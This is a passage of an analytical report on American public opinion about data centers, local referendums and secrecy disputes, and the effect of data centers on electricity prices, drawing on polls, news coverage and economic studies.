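Proximity seems to reduce support for data centers equally in both parties. In December 2025, Change Research found that 56% of Republican-leaning voters supported building data centers nationally and 47% supported building them locally. Among Democratic-leaning voters, the figures were 33% and 24%. Local support was nine points lower than national support in each group, so the party gap was 23 points in both cases. By April 2026, about half of Republican voters still supported building data centers nationally, but a majority opposed building them locally. Many Republicans can vote against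 a data center in their town and still support the national build-out that Trump wants.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In July the POLITICO Poll found that 53% of Harris voters but only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Gallup's figure for Republicans in March was nearly twice as high. Much of the difference probably comes from people who neither support nor oppose a data center. They made up 36% of respondents in POLITICO's January survey, which also asked about a data center within three miles, whereas only 3% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. The Republican majority in other surveys may therefore include many people who do not feel strongly but lean against data centers when they have to choose.

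Fewer Americans now hold a middle position on data centers. By October, half opposed one within three miles, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026).

In August Marquette asked Wisconsin voters about banning data center construction for at least a year, which is closer to what many towns voted on than the same survey's question about costs and benefits. Overall 67% favored a ban, including 83% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 53% of Republicans. In both parties, support for a ban was 11 points lower than the share who thought the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits. At least 11% of Republicans therefore thought the costs were greater but did not favor a ban. The sample included roughly 400 Republicans, too few to be confident that a majority of the state's Republican voters favored a ban.

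Adding conditions to a question can change the answer even more. POLITICO asked people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support one if it raised their monthly energy bill (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). An extra $10 cut support in half. At $25, 39% were still in favor and 48% were opposed, and at $50 almost 60% were opposed.

Support also depends on how a data center is powered. A February survey by Blue Rose Research, described in Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026), found that supporters led opponents by 25 points if the data center ran on clean energy, while opponents led by 16 if it ran on fossil fuels. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it had an interest in this result. According to the Global Strategy Group memo, clean energy wins over mainly Democratic women, liberal Democrats, college-educated women and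 people of color. A promise to use clean energy would therefore probably narrow the party gap by reducing Democratic opposition.

The Rainey Center, a policy group, told respondents about water recycling at data centers and asked whether it made them more or less supportive. Those who said "more" outnumbered those who said "less" by 23 points among Republicans, 22 among independents and 17 among Democrats. People often say that a favorable fact has moved them, so this is weaker evidence than comparing randomly chosen groups that did and did not hear it. In May, 48% of voters told the center they wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, and 28% wanted to make it easier to build them in the United States.

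### Adding Trump's name or a candidate's party

POLITICO's January survey of 2,093 adults also suggests that naming a politician in the question may affect support. Asked about a plan to build more data centers in the United States, 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters were supportive. When the survey asked about a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country, support fell to 28% among Harris voters and from 36% to 15% among people undecided about the midterms.

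Plautz and Marshall write that the shifts were largest among Democrats and undecided voters. If Trump voters had stayed at 61%, the party gap would have grown from 12 points to 33. But the political scientist Barry Rabe pointed out to them that the wording also added a mention of AI models, so Trump's name may not explain the whole change. Plautz and Marshall also do not say that the sample was split at random.

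The local ballots did not include the cue. If it works as it seemed to in January, leaving it out would have helped Democrats and Republicans vote alike, though some voters surely knew where Trump stood.

In October, POLITICO asked respondents about hypothetical candidates from each party. Supporting a nearby data center hurt both parties' candidates about equally. 41% of respondents said they would be less likely to back a Republican who did so, and 39% said the same of a Democrat. Opposing one helped Democrats more, with 47% saying they would be more likely to back a Democrat who did so, compared with 36% for a Republican. Respondents may have found the Democrat's opposition more believable, since nearly half said Republicans were the party more eager to build data centers, up from 38% in January.

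A later Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). So by November, voters saw a bigger difference between the parties on data centers than there was among voters themselves.

### Reasons, and whether they differ by party

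Pollsters have used different questions to find out what people dislike about data centers. In April, Gallup asked opponents on its web panel to give their reasons in their own words. In January, POLITICO asked all the adults in its poll about the drawbacks of data centers. In an October survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them.

| Reason | Gallup, opponents | POLITICO, all adults | TrueDot, registered voters |
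|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills or living costs | 20% | 29% | 23% |
| Energy use, blackouts or strain on the grid | 18% | 24% | 15% |
| Water | 18% | – | 13% |
| Local quality of life, including traffic and other uses for the land | 22% | – | – |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% | – | – |
| Cost to taxpayers | – | 23% | – |
| AI itself | 14% | – | 15% |

Power bills are the most common concern in the POLITICO and TrueDot surveys. In Gallup's survey, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including water and energy. A person worried about energy use may be thinking of the power bill, the environment or both, so part of the difference comes from how Gallup sorted the answers. Jobs came up mainly among people who favored a local data center, 55% of whom mentioned jobs and 13% tax revenue. In the POLITICO survey, however, job losses were the drawback that adults aged 18 to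 24 chose most often, at 30%.

None of these rankings is broken down by party, but Plautz and Marshall report that higher electricity prices and blackouts were the leading concerns largely regardless of party. Voters on both sides can blame data centers for higher bills, whether or not data centers are the cause.

Democrats and Republicans differ much more in their worry about the environment than in their opposition to data centers. In Gallup's March survey, 56% of Democrats but only 27% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about the environmental impact of AI data centers, a gap more than twice as large as the gap in opposition. Since 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed, at least 12% of all Republicans were strongly opposed without worrying a great deal about the environment, so something else must have mattered to them. According to Grist, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm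 10a Labs, finds that Republican officials often raise tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democratic officials tend to focus on the environment and resources. Voters may divide the same way, but officials' statements are only indirect evidence of that.

The reasons people give may also not distinguish opponents from supporters. Jones reports that 78% of people worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who were not worried. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who were not worried. Concern about bills may be so common that it is a poor predictor of who will object.

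In a YouGov survey designed by Stephen Ansolabehere, the best predictor of support for a data center was whether people expected it to make their community a better or worse place to live. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* notes that this judgment can reflect noise, traffic, jobs, pollution and appearance. Republicans and Democrats could therefore reach the same judgment for different reasons.

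Distrust of the AI industry may affect the answers more than the 14% or 15% in the table suggests. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but respond to a proposed data center by judging the AI industry as a whole.

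### From an answer to a vote

People can have an opinion on data centers without considering the issue important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points to exit polls in which a majority called data centers a top issue. In NBC's exit poll, cited by Lundry, 56% rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their vote for Congress, but only 23% chose "crucial", close to the one in four in the AP Voter Poll. When people had to pick a single most important issue, 5% of Wisconsin voters chose data centers in Marquette's August survey, and 3% of voters nationally did in TrueDot's.

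TrueDot split its sample at random to test how the question's wording affected the answers. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The other half could first say that those positions had no influence, and only 33% reported any. By that measure, the wording accounted for close to half of the apparent influence.

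In the same survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. In Real Clear Politics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, a speaker named Buchanan warned Republicans that voters care about "being listened to" and do not go to the polls to vote for or against data centers. Local ballot measures on data centers are different because people vote directly on that issue.

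Turnout is another reason for caution with surveys of all adults, because young people vote less often. In Annenberg's survey, opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, compared with 57% among those 65 and older. Still, the 76% opposed in the CBS exit poll suggests that the electorate was no more favorable to data centers than the public. NBC's exit poll also found 76%, but the networks have shared one exit poll in past elections, so this may be the same result reported twice.

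A town whose voters are 60% Republican, 20% independent and 20% Democratic would vote 70% for limits if each group supported them at the rate at which it opposed a local data center in the national exit poll. The limit side's share was slightly lower than that in Piqua, Ohio, and ten points higher in Wilmington. National opinion alone could therefore have produced a lopsided result in a Republican town.

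That calculation assumes that people vote the way they answer pollsters. In POLITICO's January poll, roughly a quarter of respondents did not know what a data center was or misidentified its main function. Among respondents who lived within a mile of a data center, 53% were willing to accept a new one, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city residents are more used to data centers.

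People responding to a real proposal also have more options than "favor" and "oppose". Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, observes that some residents who organize against a project want it gone, some want time to examine it, and others want better terms. All of them might tell Gallup that they are opposed, yet a permanent ban would satisfy only some. Miklian also cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend hearings have outsized influence on land-use decisions, whereas a survey gives their opinions no extra weight.

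## Reports from the towns: secrecy, zoning and the demand for local control

Murdock, Nebraska, has about 275 people. In the summer of 2026, conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, filled its firehouse to complain that data center development was moving too fast. Labor leaders argued the other side. Weissert and Bryan (2026) covered the dispute for the Associated Press in *Polarized America united around one issue*.

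Nobody had announced a data center there, and residents were reacting to land deals whose purpose they had to guess. The energy company Tenaska was considering an option on more than 1,300 acres along a nearby highway, and activists feared that a data center with its own gas plant would follow. Tenaska said only that it was studying power for "large loads", which might include a data center. The data center operator CyrusOne controlled nearly 400 acres outside another town in the county but had not announced a project either.

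Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer, worried about losing land that grows food. Ken Winston, the Sierra Club's attorney, accepted that data centers will "happen somewhere" but wanted communities to be able to refuse them. Mike Gage, who leads the state's AFL-CIO union federation, expected construction work and some permanent jobs but also worried about AI replacing workers. Heather McKenzie, who works in labor relations and wants more data centers in Nebraska, agreed with opponents that the projects were being "sprung on" people, and thought this was why many viewed them badly.

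Unions and environmental groups usually both support Democrats, but they took opposite sides in Murdock. Developers' offers for land could divide the farmers too. Local land sells for about $10,000 an acre, and developers sometimes offer four times that. Stroy conceded that she would find such an offer hard to turn down.

Cass County, which includes Murdock, approved a 12-month moratorium. The case gives a good idea of who came to the firehouse, but the county held no public vote, so it is unclear how many residents agreed with them.

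### One demand, several reasons

Stroy and Winston could both ask for the right to say no to a data center without agreeing on what was wrong with it. One opponent might worry about farmland and another about the climate.

In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water attorney whose family grows pecans, ran for the county commission as a Republican partly because of Project Jupiter, a planned $165 billion data center complex. Water was the main worry, but she also complained that "we didn't get enough information". In Kalkaska, Michigan, Ryan Wagner, a self-described MAGA Republican, joined a left-leaning environmental activist to fight a project. Wagner said of Democrats in a New York Times interview, "We've been foes for a long time" (quoted in Tangermann, *Democrat and Republican Voters United on Key Issue*).

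Elena Schlossberg has fought data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, for a decade. "It's never been red versus blue," she told Roytburg (2025) in *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds*. In western Ohio, the former Republican lawmaker Gene Krebs had never seen the people of Preble County "so universally upset", according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio data center boom faces political resistance*.

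These accounts are better evidence of how people cooperate than of how often they do. Reporters look for surprising pairings, such as a Trump supporter working with an environmentalist, and two Democrats running a petition drive together would be less likely to make the national news. Nobody has counted the mixed groups, and the people quoted are mostly organizers or candidates, who have good reason to describe their support as broad. The surveys are much better evidence of how many Republicans and Democrats object.

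### Port Washington and Wilmington

Officials in Port Washington, Wisconsin, revealed tentative plans for a data center at a council meeting on January 8, 2025. The developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, did not yet have a company to run it. The city and the neighboring town then approved an annexation agreement on the same day, according to WPR. Without the agreement, the land would have been protected from annexation until 2026. The agreement allowed Cloverleaf to pitch the site to companies such as Google or Meta, so local officials had advanced the project before anyone could tell residents which company would run it.

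Mayor Ted Neitzke argued that the advantages "far outweigh the cons" and that the project could halve residents' property taxes. Neitzke, a former teacher and school superintendent, also calls himself an environmentalist, according to *Two Wisconsin Mayors Grapple With the Data Center Gold Rush* (Laude, 2025).

Vantage Data Centers later took on the $15 billion campus, which Oracle and OpenAI will use. Local leaders approved it after multiple public hearings, according to TMJ4's *Wisconsin comedian Charlie Berens talks data centers*. Part of the process was therefore public, but residents can only speak at a hearing, and the council makes the decision.

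The city also created a tax district to support the campus. In response, a group called Great Lakes Neighbors United collected more than 1,000 signatures for an initiative to require voter approval of large tax districts in future. Carri Prom, one of the group's founders, told POLITICO that "none of us are specifically anti-development", a remark that Daily Caller News Foundation's *Small Wisconsin Town Rebukes Trump-Backed Project In Stunning Vote* repeats. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, which represents tech companies and developers, warned of "significant consequences" for competitiveness and national security if such referendums spread (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*).

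The initiative passed by about two to one. Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026) puts turnout at nearly 51% of the city's registered voters, so about a third of those registered voted yes. That is well short of a majority of residents but far more than the thousand or so who signed the petition. Afterward, the group's founder, Christine Le Jeune, said, "Tonight, democracy worked the way it's supposed to" (NOTUS's *Wisconsin City Passes America's First Anti-Data Center Referendum*).

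In Wilmington, Ohio, the fight was over zoning. The city rezoned four pieces of rural residential land as light industrial to make way for a $6 billion data center. Rezoning is often the decision that matters most, because the owner can then usually build anything the new zoning allows, subject to a review of the plans.

Opponents called themselves Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development. They were collecting signatures for a referendum by late February 2026 and filed them on March 20, according to Ballotpedia. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then, but the new zoning would have remained in place, so residents still had a practical reason to vote it down in November.

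"Responsible development" also appears in the names of campaign groups in Janesville, Wisconsin, in Arizona and behind Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment. Organizers may choose the phrase because it sounds moderate. It also suits both members who would accept a data center on better terms and those who would never accept one.

### How a project stays secret

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a local government promises a developer to keep details of a deal from the public. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a guide for people who want to regulate data centers. An official who has signed one may be unable to tell residents which company is coming or how much water it would use.

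A developer can also act through a shell company, a separate firm whose name doesn't reveal its owner, so residents who search the land records or read the application can't tell from the name who is behind the project. Code names have the same effect. According to *Data dispatch, for the week ending March 27, 2026* (wisconsindata, 2026), Meta's preliminary plan for a site near Beloit, Wisconsin, went by "Project Cornmaze", and some local officials knew about it before it became public in March 2026.

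Developers have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. They argue that publicity tips off competitors and weakens their position when they negotiate tax incentives. Land prices are probably another reason. If farmland sells for $10,000 an acre and owners discover that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies, the price is likely to rise. Sometimes a developer can't name the tenant because it applies for permits before finding one, as Cloverleaf did when it sought the Port Washington agreement.

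These reasons are much stronger while a company is choosing a site than when a council is about to vote. In Pima County, Arizona, NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose the details. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, bars its officials and employees from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

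Secrecy can also turn people against a project before they have heard the case for it. In southwest Wisconsin, an anonymous developer proposed a data center of about 500 acres. At a meeting in spring 2026, residents of the town of Cassville voted 44 to 0 to ban data centers, despite the promise of 50 jobs and more than $5.5 million a year in property tax (Civic Media, 2026). Only people who chose to attend voted, so the result doesn't show that the whole area was opposed. *How a Driftless Area Data Center Deal Fell Apart* (Kertscher, 2026) reports that the proposal had some support, as well as louder opposition, before the deal failed.

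Wisconsin legislators considered a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements in data center deals. The law firm Husch Blackwell called it the session's most bipartisan data center proposal (*The data center reckoning is coming to your state*). State Senator André Jacque, a Republican, testified for it, as did the comedian Charlie Berens in a recorded statement about residents who felt "cut out of the process" (Seehafer News). UpNorthNews reported that the session ended without stronger oversight of data centers (*The WI Legislature failed to improve data center oversight*).

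### "The most bipartisan issue since beer"

Berens, who grew up in Wisconsin and makes the web series *Manitowoc Minute*, also said the best-known line about the politics of data centers. UpNorthNews reports that he said it at a town hall in Juneau. B105's *Charlie Berens criticizes data centers* gives a slightly different version from a forum in Dodge County, where Juneau is. WisPolitics' *Community town hall featuring Charlie Berens to address data center impacts* (2026) announced the Juneau meeting for Tuesday, March 10, 2026.

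But Berens had already used the line two days earlier, about a hundred miles away. The Monroe Times' *Cripes, a data center in SW Wisconsin?* quotes it in full from a Sunday meeting in Potosi: "This is the most bipartisan issue since beer." *Community gathers to discuss data center development in the driftless* (Anders, 2026) dates that meeting to March 8 and reports more than 500 attendees. Tangermann also places the remark in southwest Wisconsin, where Potosi is. Berens, a touring comedian, most likely told the same joke twice.

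In Potosi, Berens made the joke while complaining about NDAs and shell companies. He said tech companies want people "arguing about cultural issues" so that they miss what is happening, and listed those who had come together instead: "Democrats, Republicans, farmers, freaking bird watchers". In Juneau, he told about 400 people that he objected to the secrecy around Meta's data center in nearby Beaver Dam and wanted "Beaver Dam to decide for Beaver Dam", according to Daily Dodge's *Charlie Berens Speaks to "People's Town Hall"*.

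Not everyone in Potosi was persuaded. Travis Tranel, a Republican state representative, confronted Berens as Berens tried to leave. Berens went back to the stage and clarified that the state's natural resources department would monitor water use, and that he was more worried about chemicals in the cooling water.

A comedian made the remark almost eight months before the November vote, to people who had given up a warm Sunday to discuss data centers, and it doesn't measure anything. Tangermann supports it with the pollster Charles Franklin's comment that party made "stunningly little difference" in Wisconsin. The comment appears alongside a February figure, that 70% of voters there saw more costs than benefits, but the parties were 30 points apart at the time.

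### When a city refuses the petition

Residents who felt shut out of the original decision sometimes could not force a vote on it either. In Trenton, Ohio, a city of about 15,000, residents objected for months to a 250 MW data center on 141 acres of former farmland. WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the city had hidden the deal or handled it like any other. Opponents then petitioned for a charter amendment, but the council refused to put it on the ballot.

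The prosecutor's office based the number of signatures needed for a petition to ban data centers in Trenton, Ohio, on turnout at the preceding election, but it thought the city had the last say (WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026)). The Ohio Supreme Court later overruled the council on the number. When voters approved the cap on new data centers, Knobel notes, the developer Prologis was already building the project that had started the dispute.

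Heath, Ohio, also rejected petitions to ban data centers above 25 MW. The surrounding county already had 49 data centers approved, under construction or operating, according to The Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data center ban*.

In Independence, Missouri, opponents filed a referendum petition against a data center's tax incentives on March 3, 2026. Two days later a city spokesperson said that the charter did not allow a referendum on the matter. The petitioners sued the city clerk, and on March 25 a judge sided with the city.

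Marana, Arizona, rezoned land for a 600-acre data center campus. A group called Arizonans for Responsible Development submitted petitions against it, but the town clerk rejected them because they lacked legal descriptions of the land. The group then asked to withdraw the petitions, and the clerk refused. According to Ballotpedia, local residents sued over the rejection, and Fremont Peak Properties, a company belonging to the developer Beale Infrastructure, sued over the refusal to let the group withdraw the petitions.

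A city can have a legitimate legal reason to refuse a petition. The judge in Independence agreed with the city's reading of the law, and a legal description lets people know exactly which land a petition concerns. Trenton was the only place where a court found that the council had been wrong. But residents who see a city defend a project and then reject a petition against it can easily conclude that both decisions have the same motive. A refusal can bring people into a campaign who had no strong view on data centers.

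### A vote on the next project

Janesville, Wisconsin, is the best test of whether people wanted local control for its own sake, because by November there was no data center left to stop.

General Motors made vehicles at a site in Janesville, Wisconsin, from 1919 to 2008, and the city now owns the empty site. The developer Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW data center campus of 11 buildings. No Janesville Data Center petitioned to require a public vote on large developments there. The group needed 3,915 signatures and the clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). In February the council put the question on the November ballot.

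George Cullen, who heads the local chamber of commerce, pointed out to PBS that the site contributed no money to the city's budget or schools (*Janesville, once a symbol of the Great Recession*). Opponents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns. The proposal failed, but the initiative to limit data centers still passed with about 63% of the vote. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer for the measure, said it made local government "more accountable to the citizens" (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

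In Grove City, Ohio, the developer Headwaters wanted to build at least six warehouses of servers on Rensch Road. In response, a group called Protect Grove City proposed Issue 28, a charter amendment requiring a citywide vote on very large developments. *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent large developments* (Geniusz, 2026) describes the amendment as an attempt to prevent the data center, though the amendment's text also covers other projects.

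| Place | What triggers a public vote | What needs no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | A new tax district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million | A data center that needs no such district |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Development on the former General Motors site costing more than $450 million | Anything elsewhere in the city |
| Grove City, Ohio | More than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | Projects below all three limits |

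A project in Grove City needs to exceed only one of the limits to be covered. On The Grove Guys, a local podcast, the organizers estimated that the city's hospital uses about 40,000 gallons of water a day and that data centers of the proposed size typically use 500,000 to a million. By those estimates, even a hospital would be far below the 500,000-gallon limit. A data center that reuses its cooling water could also stay below it, but a large one would still exceed the 20 MW limit. The 50-acre limit is the most likely to affect other projects, such as a big housing development or an industrial park. Opponents of Issue 28 objected that it could hurt growth unrelated to data centers.

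Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more openness about data centers, told Schulz that voters were "tired of being cut out". The Janesville result supports that view, since the measure offered voters only a say over the site. But some of them may have wanted protection against the next data center.

The returns as a whole suggest that most people cared more about stopping data centers than about changing who decides. In Lundry's count, outright bans did far better than procedural rules that did not mention data centers. The procedural rules probably lost some votes because they also affect other kinds of building, and their results include the lopsided defeat in Harwood. But the measures in Janesville and Grove City also fell well short of the usual margin for a ban.

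### What officials and developers answer

Business groups in Wisconsin argue that a public vote on a single project discourages investors, because a developer may spend heavily on land, engineering and negotiations and then lose the vote. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce told Schulz that a referendum "introduces another level of uncertainty" and that companies can go elsewhere. Janesville's site would be hard to market even without a vote, because it needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Data Center Myth v. Reality* (2026) argues more broadly that lawmakers should encourage investment and stop targeting data centers.

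The mechanism is plausible, but the rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Janesville's site stood empty for most of two decades without such a rule, so the vote cannot explain why the site has been hard to redevelop, though the vote might keep it empty for longer. The risk is probably greater in Grove City, where an ordinary 50-acre project would now need a campaign as well as a permit.

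A second argument is that residents already have representatives. Council members can study a proposal for months and bargain over noise, water or money, whereas voters can only answer yes or no. A referendum can also suspend a town's rules until the vote. Mayor Russell Whipple of Mason, Michigan, gave this as the reason for repealing a data center ordinance that residents had petitioned against. Waiting for the election would have left the ordinance suspended for five months, while repeal let the council write a new one immediately.

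Council elections are a slow remedy, however. Voters in Prince William County threw out officials over data centers, according to Schlossberg, but a new council may take office after construction has begun. NDAs further weaken the case for relying on elections, because residents can hardly instruct officials or judge their work if the officials cannot say what they are negotiating.

### Who can overrule a town

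Even when a town wins control over a project, the state may still decide part of it. In Pataskala, Ohio, Aligned Data Centers planned three large buildings on about 89 acres, with a natural-gas fuel cell to generate electricity. The company could not give the city council specific information about the power supply because the Ohio Power Siting Board, a state body, would decide on it after the city had approved the site. The council rejected the plan, and every member cited the missing information, according to The Reporting Project's *Pataskala residents cheer city council vote to reject site plan*.

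Opponents in Grove City raised the same problem. The online petition *Say no to the Rensch Rd data center in Grove City Ohio* claims that a state law, House Bill 15, lets data centers build their own power plants without local approval. If so, the vote that Issue 28 requires would be residents' only chance to weigh in on the plant.

Preemption can also restrict data centers. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large ones, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted approvals pending audits of their effect on the grid. Both decisions bind even towns that might want a project. A national pause would bind such towns across the country. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposes a pause and has called it a potentially "dangerous prospect" in the competition with China.

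Politicians in both parties have resisted state control. South Dakota's Republican legislature protected local authority over data centers, which helps both towns that ban them and towns that welcome them. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium. Winston's position in Murdock, that communities should be able to say no "if they don't want them", implies that other communities may say yes, so it doesn't support a national ban.

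## Electricity bills: what price data and rate studies show

Voters in both parties often blame data centers for higher power bills. On the PJM grid, which runs from New Jersey to northern Illinois, data centers do account for a large part of a jump in costs that began to reach customers in June 2025. Elsewhere, most studies find that data centers have so far raised bills slightly or not at all. Yet the limit side won about as easily outside PJM as inside it.

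### How a data center can raise or lower a bill

When demand grows faster than supply, everyone pays more for power, including people who use no more than before. Many grid operators buy electricity in an hourly market, where the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all the others. Some also hold auctions for capacity, which is a power plant's commitment to be available at peak demand. The auction price, called the capacity price, likewise applies to all the capacity the operator buys there.

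Suppose a grid needs 100 MW of capacity, and power plants offer 100 MW at $30 per MW per day and another 5 MW at $270. A data center that needs 5 MW raises the price of all 105 MW to $270. The other customers' daily cost rises from $3,000 to $27,000, although the data center accounts for less than 5% of demand. They pay the higher price even if the data center pays in full for its own capacity.

A data center can also raise bills by requiring new lines, substations or power plants, if state regulators let the utility recover the cost from other customers. The Rutgers Bloustein School points out that utilities usually spread such costs across their whole service territory, so the town that hosts a data center pays little more than its neighbors.

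But a data center can lower bills too, because much of what a utility spends doesn't depend on how much power it sells. For example, a utility with $1 billion in fixed costs and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) has an average fixed cost of 10 cents per kWh. If a data center buys another billion kWh and requires $50 million of new equipment, the average falls to about 9.5 cents. If the equipment costs $150 million instead, the average rises to about 10.5 cents. The average also rises to 10.5 cents if the utility spends the $50 million and the data center never opens.

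### The jump in PJM's capacity price

PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its capacity price rose about ninefold between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26. A household's yearly share of the cost is roughly its demand at the peak, in MW, times the price per MW-day, times 365. The table shows this cost for a household that draws 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) at the peak. The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

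| Delivery year (June to May) | Capacity price per MW-day | Yearly cost at 3 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The first jump added $264 a year, or $22 a month. Actual bills vary because some utilities supply their own capacity and all of them need a reserve on top of expected demand. New Jersey's customers are fully exposed to PJM's prices, and their average bills rose about 17% to 20% in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the increase partly to capacity costs.

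Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated how much data centers added to auction costs by recalculating the auctions without their demand. It attributed $9.3 billion (63%) of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centers, according to RTO Insider. For the auction held in July 2026, it attributed $6.3 billion (38%) of $16.4 billion to them, and for the last four auctions together, $29.4 billion (46%) of $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. The share has probably fallen partly because a price cap now limits how much extra demand can add to the cost.

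These sums include what data centers pay for their own capacity, so they overstate the effect on other customers. For the 3 kW household, 63% of the 2025–26 cost would be $187, and the true effect would be somewhat lower.

The industry's own estimate is not much smaller. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Data Center Coalition, compares the 2024–25 and 2025–26 auctions. It attributes about half of the price increase to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to other changes such as plant retirements and new market rules. Half of the household's increase is $132 a year, or $11 a month. No such split is exact, because a shortage can require both a new data center and a closed power plant, and the same dollars could then be attributed to either one.

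PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so these prices partly reflect demand that did not exist yet. RTO Insider quotes the monitor's finding that forecast data center demand alone more than doubled the first auction's revenue. Customers can therefore pay for capacity to serve a data center before it opens, or even if it never opens.

High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, although they should encourage construction. The July auction drew only about 525 MW of new resources, according to Utility Dive. PJM (2026) reported that the auction ended 6,831 MW short of what the grid needs for reliability. Lahvis and colleagues blame delays in getting permits and equipment, as well as the auction's design, which guarantees a price for only one year. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW by 2030.

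### Why national studies find a smaller effect

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have smaller price increases than average. Beer and colleagues note that the laboratory found an exception in PJM. Growing demand also might not be the cause of the smaller increases, because data center developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap.

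Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, used a 1947 map of planned interstate highways to estimate how data centers affect residential electricity prices. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates, and data centers tend to be built near the cables. States with more miles in the original plan therefore got more data centers for a reason that should be unrelated to today's electricity prices. Using this difference between states, with data from 2015 to 2024 and adjustments for population and economic output, they estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% (95% confidence interval: 1.4% to 12.1%).

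The study's weakness is that its highway map never changes, so Watten and colleagues could use it only to compare states with others in their region, not to compare each state with itself over time. If highway mileage is related to electricity prices other than through data centers, the estimate is wrong. A simpler comparison within states found an effect close to zero. The study is therefore better evidence that data centers did not raise rates much before 2025 than that they lowered them.

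That finding is compatible with the PJM figures, because the study's data end in 2024 and customers did not start paying the higher capacity price until June 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, also finds that average prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then outpaced it in 2025. The review attributes this to several regional factors, not to demand growth alone. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse their result. Buyers may wait up to seven years for a gas turbine, for example.

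A third approach is to simulate the market. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, modeled which power plants would have run each hour from 2021 to 2025 with and without data centers. It found that data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. The increase was more than 10% in the region that includes Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state. It was very small in Texas, which has the second most, probably because companies there have built so much new generating capacity.

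Kay and colleagues hold the supply of power plants fixed, so their model cannot capture savings from plants that companies build to meet growing demand. It also leaves out capacity payments and new power lines. Watten and colleagues measured the whole residential price after years of construction, so the two papers can both be right about the same state.

Data centers use about 4.5% of the country's electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects their share to reach 9.5% to 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Kay and colleagues estimate that wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, and by 50% if companies build every data center they have announced and run them heavily.

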